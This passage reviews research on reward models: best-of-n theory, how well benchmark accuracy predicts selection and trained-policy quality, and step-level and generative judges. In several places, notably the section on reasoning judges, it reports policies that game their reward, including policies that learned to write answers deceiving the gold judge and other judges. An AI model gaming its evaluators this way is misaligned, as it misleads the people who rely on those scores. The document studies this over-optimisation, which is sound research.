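In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off for any generator and any imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error, ε², as the average squared gap between its score and the true reward over the generator's answers, so the error depends on the generator. If right answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reward model scores traps at about 1, then ε² is near zero for A and about 0.1 for B.

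The analysis also depends on how often the generator writes good answers, which it measures with the coverage coefficient, C. C is the average, over a better target policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the target divided by its probability under the generator. If the target writes only right answers, in the same proportions as the generator does, C is 1 divided by the fraction of the generator's answers that are right. C is then 2.5 for a generator that is right 40% of the time and 100 for one that is right 1% of the time.

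With R as the highest possible reward, the expected shortfall of best-of-n against the target is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²),

once n is large enough. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make any single answer up to n times as likely. The average squared error on the selected answers can therefore be up to n times ε², and the typical error up to the square root of that.

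Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow with √n, as the second term suggests. They also show that tuning n doesn't always solve the problem. In the worst case, the shortfall of best-of-n at its best n shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks as fast as ε. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.001 would give best-of-n a shortfall of about 0.01 and the best method a shortfall of about 0.001.

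Best-of-n comes close to the best possible result under a stricter condition, which limits the largest probability ratio between target and generator as well as the average ratio. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition, because a target that always answers correctly can raise every right answer's probability by the same factor. The best n is then roughly that factor times log(R/ε). For generator B this is 2.5 × log(1/0.32), or 2.9, and B's success rate peaks at n = 3. The close match is partly luck, since the theory leaves a constant unspecified. A developer also usually wouldn't know the error or the factor for a given prompt.

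The same work proposes an alternative to best-of-n called InferenceTimePessimism. In best-of-n, the number of samples, n, determines both how widely the method searches for good answers and how strongly it can favour high-scoring ones. InferenceTimePessimism sets a threshold based on the sampled scores and accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, so extra samples no longer push the choice towards the most extreme score.

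The researchers tested both methods with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The results below show the percentage increase in accuracy over the ordinary answers of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on two sets of math problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, alternative | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
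| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Using OASST, a reward model from the Open Assistant project, to pick among Phi-3-Mini's answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems but raised it slightly on the harder MATH problems. As the theory predicts, OASST's picks for several generators on GSM8K improved at first and then got worse as the number of samples grew. The two strongest reward models still gave large gains at 8,192 samples, so taking many samples is not harmful in itself.

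The comparison gives the alternative an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. The researchers suspect this is because answers were scored as right or wrong, a case where best-of-n should already do well.

### Does a benchmark score predict good selection?

A developer can't work out ε without knowing the true rewards, but a benchmark score might be an adequate substitute. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each reward model scored the same answers, and the researchers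 graded its top choice as if it were Tulu's only answer.

The average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result across the seven tests. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality correlated most strongly with overall selection. Scores in the maths domain predicted results on the mathematics and coding tests especially well. Correlations were weaker for IFEval (instruction following) and PopQA (factual recall). Results on those two tests were also less closely related to results on the other tests, so part of the weakness probably comes from the tests themselves.

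The correlation of 0.87 covers reward models of very different quality. Malik and colleagues list benchmark and selection scores for 17 reward models that they also used in PPO training, including three deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the two scores correlate at about 0.92. Without those three, the correlation drops to about 0.66. The benchmark is very good for identifying a broken reward model but less reliable for choosing between two decent ones. For example, two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark and 49.2 and 50.0 as selectors. Another, trained on Tulu's preference data, scored 55.6 on the benchmark but 51.5 as a selector.

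Of the 17 reward models, the three that were best at picking the Tulu generator's best answers were all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though this gave them a different lineage from the generator. The same three gave poor results when they were later used to train that policy.

All of these results come from one fairly weak generator. Malik and colleagues also tried the finished version of Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but rejected them because more of their 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. If 15 of 16 answers are right, even a random pick succeeds 94% of the time.

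This reason makes sense for telling reward models apart, but it limits what the result shows about reuse. With the stronger generators, a reward model's success on one test no longer predicted its success on the others. The researchers took this to mean that the experiment had lost its signal. It could also mean that a strong generator's remaining errors differ more from task to task, in which case a single benchmark score would be a poorer guide to how well a reward model selects among that generator's answers.

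### The same reward models on four generators

PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes a test that can show whether the generator matters. They took prompts from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval. Four generators (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B) each wrote 32 answers per prompt. They then generally discarded prompts on which a generator was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This filter deals with the problem of strong generators by keeping only prompts on which the choice of answer matters, but it also makes the results overstate how much selection would help on an ordinary mix of prompts.

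For each reward model, the researchers plotted a best-of-k curve, which shows how often the model's top choice was correct when it picked from k answers. They calculated this for every k from 1 to 32 by drawing random groups of k from the 32 answers. They recorded the curve's highest point and its value at k = 32. If the highest point is above the value at k = 32, a smaller group would have given better results, although random variation can also create a small gap.

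The table shows the percentage of correct choices for two of the generators, averaged over the five tests.

| Scorer | Llama-3-8B, peak | Llama-3-8B, k = 32 | Claude 3 Haiku, peak | Claude 3 Haiku, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61.0 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60.8 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 54.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
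| Longest answer wins | 44.8 | 31.7 | 46.7 | 35.5 |

Reward models rank very differently depending on the generator. At k = 32, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is the second best of 14 scorers for Llama-3-8B but only the ninth best for Claude 3 Haiku. OffsetBias is tenth for Llama-3-8B, even though it is built on Llama 3, and second for Claude 3 Haiku. Athene-RM-70B is first for all four generators.

The swings are too large to be chance, given roughly 640 prompts per generator. But differences in how the generators write may not explain all of the swings, because each generator had its own random selection of prompts. Programming prompts may account for part of OffsetBias's rise, since it was far better than any other reward model on the programming benchmark MBPP-Plus.

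The shape of the curve also depends on the generator. Between its peak and k = 32, InternLM2-7B-Reward loses 2.7 points on Llama-3-8B's answers and 10.3 points on Claude 3 Haiku's. A developer who tuned the number of samples on Llama-3-8B would have had little warning of the larger drop on Claude 3 Haiku.

Results for GPT-4o mini support the idea that a stronger generator's errors are harder to spot. All 13 reward models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for GPT-4o mini than for Llama-3-8B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Athene-RM-70B's score fell from 0.71 to 0.65 and InternLM2-7B-Reward's from 0.66 to 0.57. The filter may have contributed, because prompts on which a strong generator sometimes fails tend to be harder.

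The clearest failure was on MBPP-Plus, where many of the best-of-k curves turned downwards as k grew. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct one 44% of the time and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward 49%, no better than guessing. Athene-RM-70B scored 68% and OffsetBias 74%. Always choosing the longer answer was right only 31% of the time, so a reward model that overrates length would do badly here. Frick and colleagues had prompted the generators to explain their code in comments, to make the answers more varied, and this may have given length more influence. But length can't explain every failure, because Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored below 50% on programs even though, in PPE's human votes, it often preferred the shorter answer when users had chosen it.

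### Scoring the steps of another model's reasoning

The reward models described so far score a finished answer. A process reward model, or step-level reward model, scores each step of a solution, and developers can use it to guide the generator while it writes. In beam search, the generator generates several versions of the next step, the reward model scores them, and the generator continues from the highest-scoring ones. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

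Beam search exposes the generator to the reward model's errors at every step. An early scoring mistake can remove all the good partial solutions, leaving the generator to continue from bad ones. In best-of-n, the generator completes every solution without the reward model's guidance, so the reward model can pick a bad solution only if the generator wrote one on its own.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested public step-level reward models on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. Most experiments used up to 256 samples. The table shows where each reward model came from and how search with it performed on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

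| Step-level reward model | Built on | Solutions used to train it | Search with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Remained poor |
| RLHFlow (two versions) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-Math-7B | Remained poor |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math | Fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Improved clearly |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improved clearly |

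For the Llama generator, search with the weaker reward models did worse than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. These reward models usually worked better with best-of-n, while the stronger ones worked better with search. On AIME24, a set of harder problems, larger batches contained a right answer much more often, but final accuracy with the reward models rose by only a modest part of that increase.

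In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a step-level reward model's general skill at finding mathematical errors seems to have mattered more than whether it was related to the model generating the solutions. Reward models that did well or poorly with one generator did the same with the other, and performance rose with their scores on a separate test of error-finding. The Qwen2.5-Math reward models worked for Llama even though they had trained only on solutions from the Qwen family. The RLHFlow models did poorly even though they were built on the same Llama model that was generating the solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that step-level reward models generalise poorly to other generators because unfamiliar solutions lead to inaccurate scores, but their results fit the simpler explanation of general skill at least as well.

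Reward models may still score unfamiliar solutions less accurately. The experiment had no reward model trained on the generator's own solutions, so it can't show how much better such a model would have done. Some failures clearly had other causes, because the researchers found the same kinds of scoring error on familiar problems. The reward models gave low scores to correct steps, high scores to clear mistakes, and very different scores to equally correct steps of different lengths.

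A reward model can also steer a generator toward the style of the policy whose solutions it was trained on. One RLHFlow reward model was trained on DeepSeek solutions, which averaged 333 tokens (word pieces), and the other on Mistral solutions, which averaged 237. With the same generator and the same number of samples, search with the DeepSeek version produced almost twice as much text. In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral version took 890 tokens and ended in 660, which contains a 6, yet the reward model gave the final line a score of 0.81. Search with the DeepSeek version took 2,419 tokens and reached the correct answer, 2,220.

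### Combining scores with votes

When a task has a short final answer, it is safer to add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, and return the answer with the highest total, than to pick the single highest-scoring solution. This would work for generator B if its right answers all matched and its wrong ones were scattered. About 40% of its solutions would then share the right answer, while at most 10% would share a wrong one, even if all the traps gave the same answer. A larger batch would then help, unless the traps scored so high that their total exceeded the right answer's. The method fails if the generator makes the same mistake more often than it is right.

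Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing an answer on MATH-500. With Skywork-PRM-7B, taking the solution whose weakest step scored highest gave 83.0% accuracy, below the 86.8% of a plain majority vote. Adding up those scores across solutions with the same answer gave 86.6%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every method scored between 87.4% and 87.8%. The researchers credit this stability to cleaner training data, from which the reward model's developers had used a language model to remove wrong steps labelled as correct. Even so, the reward model improved on voting alone by at most 0.2 points in this comparison.

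Search helped weak generators much more than strong ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 26.0% of the MATH-500 problems with a single answer, 39.0% with majority voting and 66.2% with the best combination of reward model and search method. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 83.8%, 87.2% and 91.8% respectively. The gain over voting was 27 points for the small model and under 5 for the large one, which had less room to improve. The search results are best cases, since the researchers picked the winning combination separately for each generator.

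## Does high benchmark accuracy predict a better trained policy?

High benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts a better trained policy. When reward models range from poor to good, the more accurate ones tend to train better policies, but accuracy is little help in choosing between models with similar scores. Researchers often call the link "weak", but their results range from a correlation of about 0.6 to a case in which the less accurate judges usually trained the better policies.

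Direct evidence is scarce because researchers have to train a new policy with each reward model and then judge that policy, whereas testing a reward model as a selector only requires scoring stored answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models as selectors but only 17 in PPO training, and several other studies used ten or fewer.

### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran one of the first direct tests. They built four reward models from Tulu 2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's Tulu models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. They trained one of each size on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-labelled preferences, and the other on a larger mixture of datasets. They used each reward model both to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 policy with PPO,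 then graded the trained policies on 11 tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain (points) | GSM8K maths after PPO (%) | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The policy averaged 56.8 before PPO, and all four reward models raised that average. Their RewardBench scores span almost 19 points, but the trained policies' averages span only 1.2, so large improvements in the reward model brought at most small improvements in the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score trained the policy with the lowest average. Only the 70B UltraFeedback model trained a policy with a higher average than the weakest reward model did, mostly because of its GSM8K result. Four reward models are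 too few to establish a correlation in either direction.

Some differences don't show in the average. The policy trained with the 70B mixture model won 31.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, while the other three won about 26%. The training prompts also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues took the PPO prompts from GSM8K's training set, a 70B reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A better reward model may therefore help mainly when the training prompts require the skills it is better at.

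*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) went further and reported that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train three small T5 models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these reward models for different lengths of time, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69% on relevance, 64 to 77% on factuality and 44 to 70% on completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

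This is thin evidence for a paradox. Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models, which were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, about the same as the best ones being tested. If one of these judges disagrees with the most accurate reward model, the experiment can't show which is wrong. The paper also reports its main result as the highest point on a plotted surface, not as a correlation. With noisy results, the highest point will often fall inside the range by chance, because most of the points are inside it rather than at its edges.

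### Ten reward models with known flaws

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs. To control the models' errors, they first swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a randomly picked set of pairs, using a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model then served as the gold reward, with the other nine as its imperfect copies, giving 90 combinations. A copy's accuracy is how often it agrees with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

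The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers optimised it against each reward model in two ways, with best-of-n at n = 1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty. To measure how well a copy worked, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising the copy with the gain from optimising the gold model itself:

share of possible gain = (J_copy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start),

where J is a policy's average gold reward. Suppose the policy starts at 1.0. If optimising the gold model raises it to 3.0 and optimising the copy raises it to 2.5, the copy has delivered 75% of the possible gain.

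| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The first two columns show how closely a copy's accuracy tracked its share of the gain. The last column shows the average of 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate copy's policy among the policies. A copy picked at random from nine would score 0.31 on average. The PPO figure of 0.52 is clearly better, but it implies that the most accurate copy trained the best policy in fewer than half of the cases.

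Wen and colleagues call these correlations weak, meaning that two reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. A correlation of 0.6 would still count as substantial in many fields. Accuracy accounts for roughly 41% of the variation in results under PPO and 57% under best-of-n, based on the squared Pearson correlations.

The figures also depend on the training settings. When the researchers repeated the PPO comparison with the same reward models to study the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation at zero penalty was 0.48, not 0.61. A penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank to 0.40.

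Accuracy would be a perfect guide if the reward models made only one kind of error. Suppose a copy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Wen and colleagues show that the copy's accuracy, a, then determines how much of each extra point of its score is a real gain in gold reward. They solve the relation numerically, but it has a simple form:

real share = sin²(π(a − ½)).

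About a tenth of each extra point is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. If the errors were only independent noise, all copies with 75% accuracy would be equally useful. In the best-of-n runs, however, some copies were far from this curve, and copies with similar accuracy differed in whether the gold reward eventually declined. Their errors must have included more than independent noise, even though the researchers had flipped the labels at random.

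### Which answers should the test contain?

Wen and colleagues tested whether a benchmark predicts the trained policy's quality better when it contains the target policy's own answers. They built new sets of test pairs, with the answers in each set coming from a single model.

| Source of the test answers | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
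| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own answers gave slightly better predictions than any other set for PPO, but the worst for best-of-n. Results for the single-model sets typically varied by about 0.04 when the researchers sampled new answers, so most of the differences are small relative to that variation.

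The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and paired answers from different parts of the ranking. The best predictor for PPO was accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling answer, and for best-of-n it was accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer. They attribute this to PPO moving the policy further towards highly rewarded outputs, which requires the reward model to tell good answers from very good ones.

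This is encouraging for reuse, because a benchmark could be informative about a policy even if the policy wrote none of the benchmark's answers. But all four models in the test are chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose answers may not differ much. The policy's own answers were also written before PPO training. PPO gradually changes what the policy writes, and the experiment didn't test the reward models on the answers it wrote later in training.

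Matching the benchmark prompts to the task improved prediction for best-of-n but not for PPO. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain on maths prompts, much higher than accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, that correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted maths results better, with a correlation of 0.31. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because they all change the same policy. A developer who picks a reward model for its high maths score may therefore get better maths results when using it to select outputs, but not when using it to train a policy.

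Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised accuracy's correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67.

### Policies rated by people

The main weakness of that experiment is that it measured quality with a reward model. Frick and colleagues used human voters instead when they tested their PPE benchmark. They chose nine popular, general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

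The training data was 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena users. The untrained policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of the nine reward models scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer in a DPO pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly chosen position in the ranking, and that position was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models, and users cast 12,190 votes between anonymous pairs. Each model was in about 2,000 comparisons.

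The table shows the resulting ratings beside two of PPE's accuracy measures, both based on pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all subjects (%) | Accuracy, maths (%) | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 79 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 71 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 73 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 68 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 71 | 1189 |
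| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 70 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 63 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 70 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 65 | 1172 |

Five policies scored above the untrained one, and four scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56%. Larger reward models did not always train better policies. InternLM2's 7B reward model trained a clearly better policy than its 20B version did.

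Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and 0.80 when they gave most weight to the prompt categories in which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones also predicted the ratings, with a correlation of about 0.60 over all subjects and 0.75 for maths alone.

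Other measures did not predict the trained policies' ratings. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models in PPE had almost no correlation with those ratings. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was excellent at ranking models but poor on individual votes, and the policy trained with it was one of the lowest rated. Across these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

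The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that the choice of test pairs matters at least as much as the measure. PPE's votes came from the same website whose users later rated the policies, and most of the training prompts came from the same collection of votes. RewardBench used different prompts and sources of preference. A developer whose users resemble neither group should not expect a correlation of 0.77.

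The negative result doesn't mean that high RewardBench scores are harmful in general, because the researchers had picked reward models that already scored well on it. The remaining differences were small and could reflect luck or tuning towards the benchmark. The training method also limits both results. The reward model only sorted answers that the policy had written before training, which is closer to best-of-n than to PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may have different requirements.

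### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

Generative judges offer another test, because letting a judge reason before it gives a verdict usually makes it more accurate on fixed pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, examines whether reasoning also makes the judge more useful for training a policy in creative writing.

The gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to label about 21,800 other pairs, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels, with two kinds of judge at each size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges, trained with supervised fine-tuning, name the better story immediately. Thinking judges, trained with GRPO and a reward for reaching the right verdict, write out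 their reasoning first.

The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. The 4B thinking judge reached 83% agreement in the main comparison, up from 60% before training.

The researchers then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results into an Elo rating. The gap between two Elo ratings gives the expected win rate.

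| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges were less accurate than thinking judges, but they trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Their policies led by an average of 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. In five settings, the interval for the lead was entirely above zero. By the end of training, policies trained by thinking judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

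Training a thinking judge for longer didn't always lead to a better policy either. The researchers saved several checkpoints while training one 4B judge. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one, which had 82.3%.

Judge size predicted policy quality more reliably than benchmark accuracy did. Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Thinking judges also improved with size up to 8B, but the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one. "Weak" in this study means that higher accuracy didn't predict a better policy when the judges came from different training recipes, so it doesn't rule out gains from improving a judge.

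The result has important limits:

- The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference.
- The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The answer-only judges may share more of its errors than the thinking judges do.
- Four of the eight settings use the same pair of 4B judges, and each setting has only one training run per judge. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the stored comparisons, not variation between runs.
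- High ratings didn't always go with varied writing. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

A follow-up test with a different judge was inconclusive. A much larger Qwen3 model made 80 comparisons between stories from the best policies in two settings. The answer-only policy's story won 42 of them (52.5%, with an interval of 42 to 63%). It won 17 of 40 in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges. No people rated the stories.

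Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had found the opposite earlier in the year. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges in how well they agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers, but the two kinds of judge still had very different effects in policy training. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges kept scoring higher with their own judge while their gold scores fell, whereas those trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

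But those high scores were misleading because the policies had learned to write answers that deceived the gold judge. The same strategy worked on other judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

In both studies, the judges that worked in the same way as the gold judge did better. Two studies with different tasks and training methods can't establish a rule, but they show that the answer may depend heavily on the choice of gold judge. They also make it hard to say which kind of judge would train the policy that readers prefer.

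### Similar scores, different outcomes

Even a close match on several benchmarks doesn't guarantee similar results. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative judges whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three tests:

| Test | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy of RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
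| PPE human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 |

They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain the difference. They had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each correct verdict was reached for the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that prefers the better answer because of its bullet points is right on the benchmark, but it teaches the policy to add bullet points. Across the judges they tested in training, whose HelpSteer3 accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, accuracy correlated only 0.37 with policy quality.

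*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA reasoning models, describes a similar result with reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results on the chat test ArenaHard. The largest reward model produced the best policy, while the policy trained with the 7B reward model mainly learned to write longer answers.

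Accuracy also doesn't capture reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's own outputs, which Razin and colleagues tie to training speed.

Benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance better when the judges differ more in quality. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three judges that decide whether a computer-use agent, a policy that operates software through its screen, completed its task. The researchers trained two policies in three kinds of software and measured success on new tasks with the software's own automatic checks, so they didn't need a gold judge.

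| Judge | Score on AgentRewardBench (F1) | Average success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 76.6 | 29.8 |
| CUAJudge | 62.6 | 24.8 |
| OS-Themis | 53.6 | 24.1 |

SeekJudge had the highest benchmark score and trained the best policies, by a margin of five points. The policies trained with the other two judges performed too similarly to rank, although those judges' benchmark scores differed by nine points. Accuracy may not fully explain the lead, because SeekJudge also gave graded scores and feedback on individual steps, while the other two only marked the whole task as passed or failed.

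### How much weight the correlations can bear

Most of these correlations come from very few reward models. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the three experiments with enough published data. The first correlation comes from the scores Ivison and colleagues published. The interval for Wen and colleagues is calculated as if their 90 combinations were ten independent results, because all 90 come from the same ten reward models.

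| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO | 4 | −0.35 | −0.98 to 0.92 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so these experiments can't show that accuracy predicts DPO results better than PPO results, or that PPE is a better benchmark than the one Wen and colleagues used.

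The 0.77 for PPE is probably also somewhat too high. The researchers compared more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt category against the same nine ratings. Among 50 independent measures with no real link to the ratings, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. The problem is smaller for PPE because its measures overlap a great deal and accuracy was the obvious one to try first, but the ranking of the measures still needs confirmation on new reward models.

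A narrow range of scores, by contrast, makes a real link look weaker. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of 0.8 across all reward models. Among reward models whose accuracies are only a quarter as spread out, the correlation would drop to about 0.32, because other influences on the policy vary as much as before. This could explain much of why the correlation in *R-Align* was as low as 0.37, and it applies to PPE's nine strong reward models too. In a side experiment with best-of-n, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data, possibly because their accuracies were so similar.

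Both figures are correct. The correlation over a wide range shows whether a benchmark can identify bad reward models, but a developer choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard needs the correlation over a narrow range, which is lower.

Training runs also vary by chance. Wan and colleagues repeated three of their runs and found a standard deviation of about 2 points in test success. At that level, two single runs would have to differ by more than 5 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The four policies that Ivison and colleagues trained differ by only 1.2 points on an average over 11 tests. Wan's computer-use tasks may be noisier than that average, so the 2-point figure doesn't carry over directly to other studies, but even modest variation between runs could reorder the four policies. In PPE, uncertainty in the votes would lower the correlation by only about 4%, but the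 variation between training runs is unknown because each reward model trained only one policy.

Newer benchmarks are designed to predict policy performance more closely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights a reward model's errors by how much they would harm training. This usually raises the correlation, though it can still be weak.

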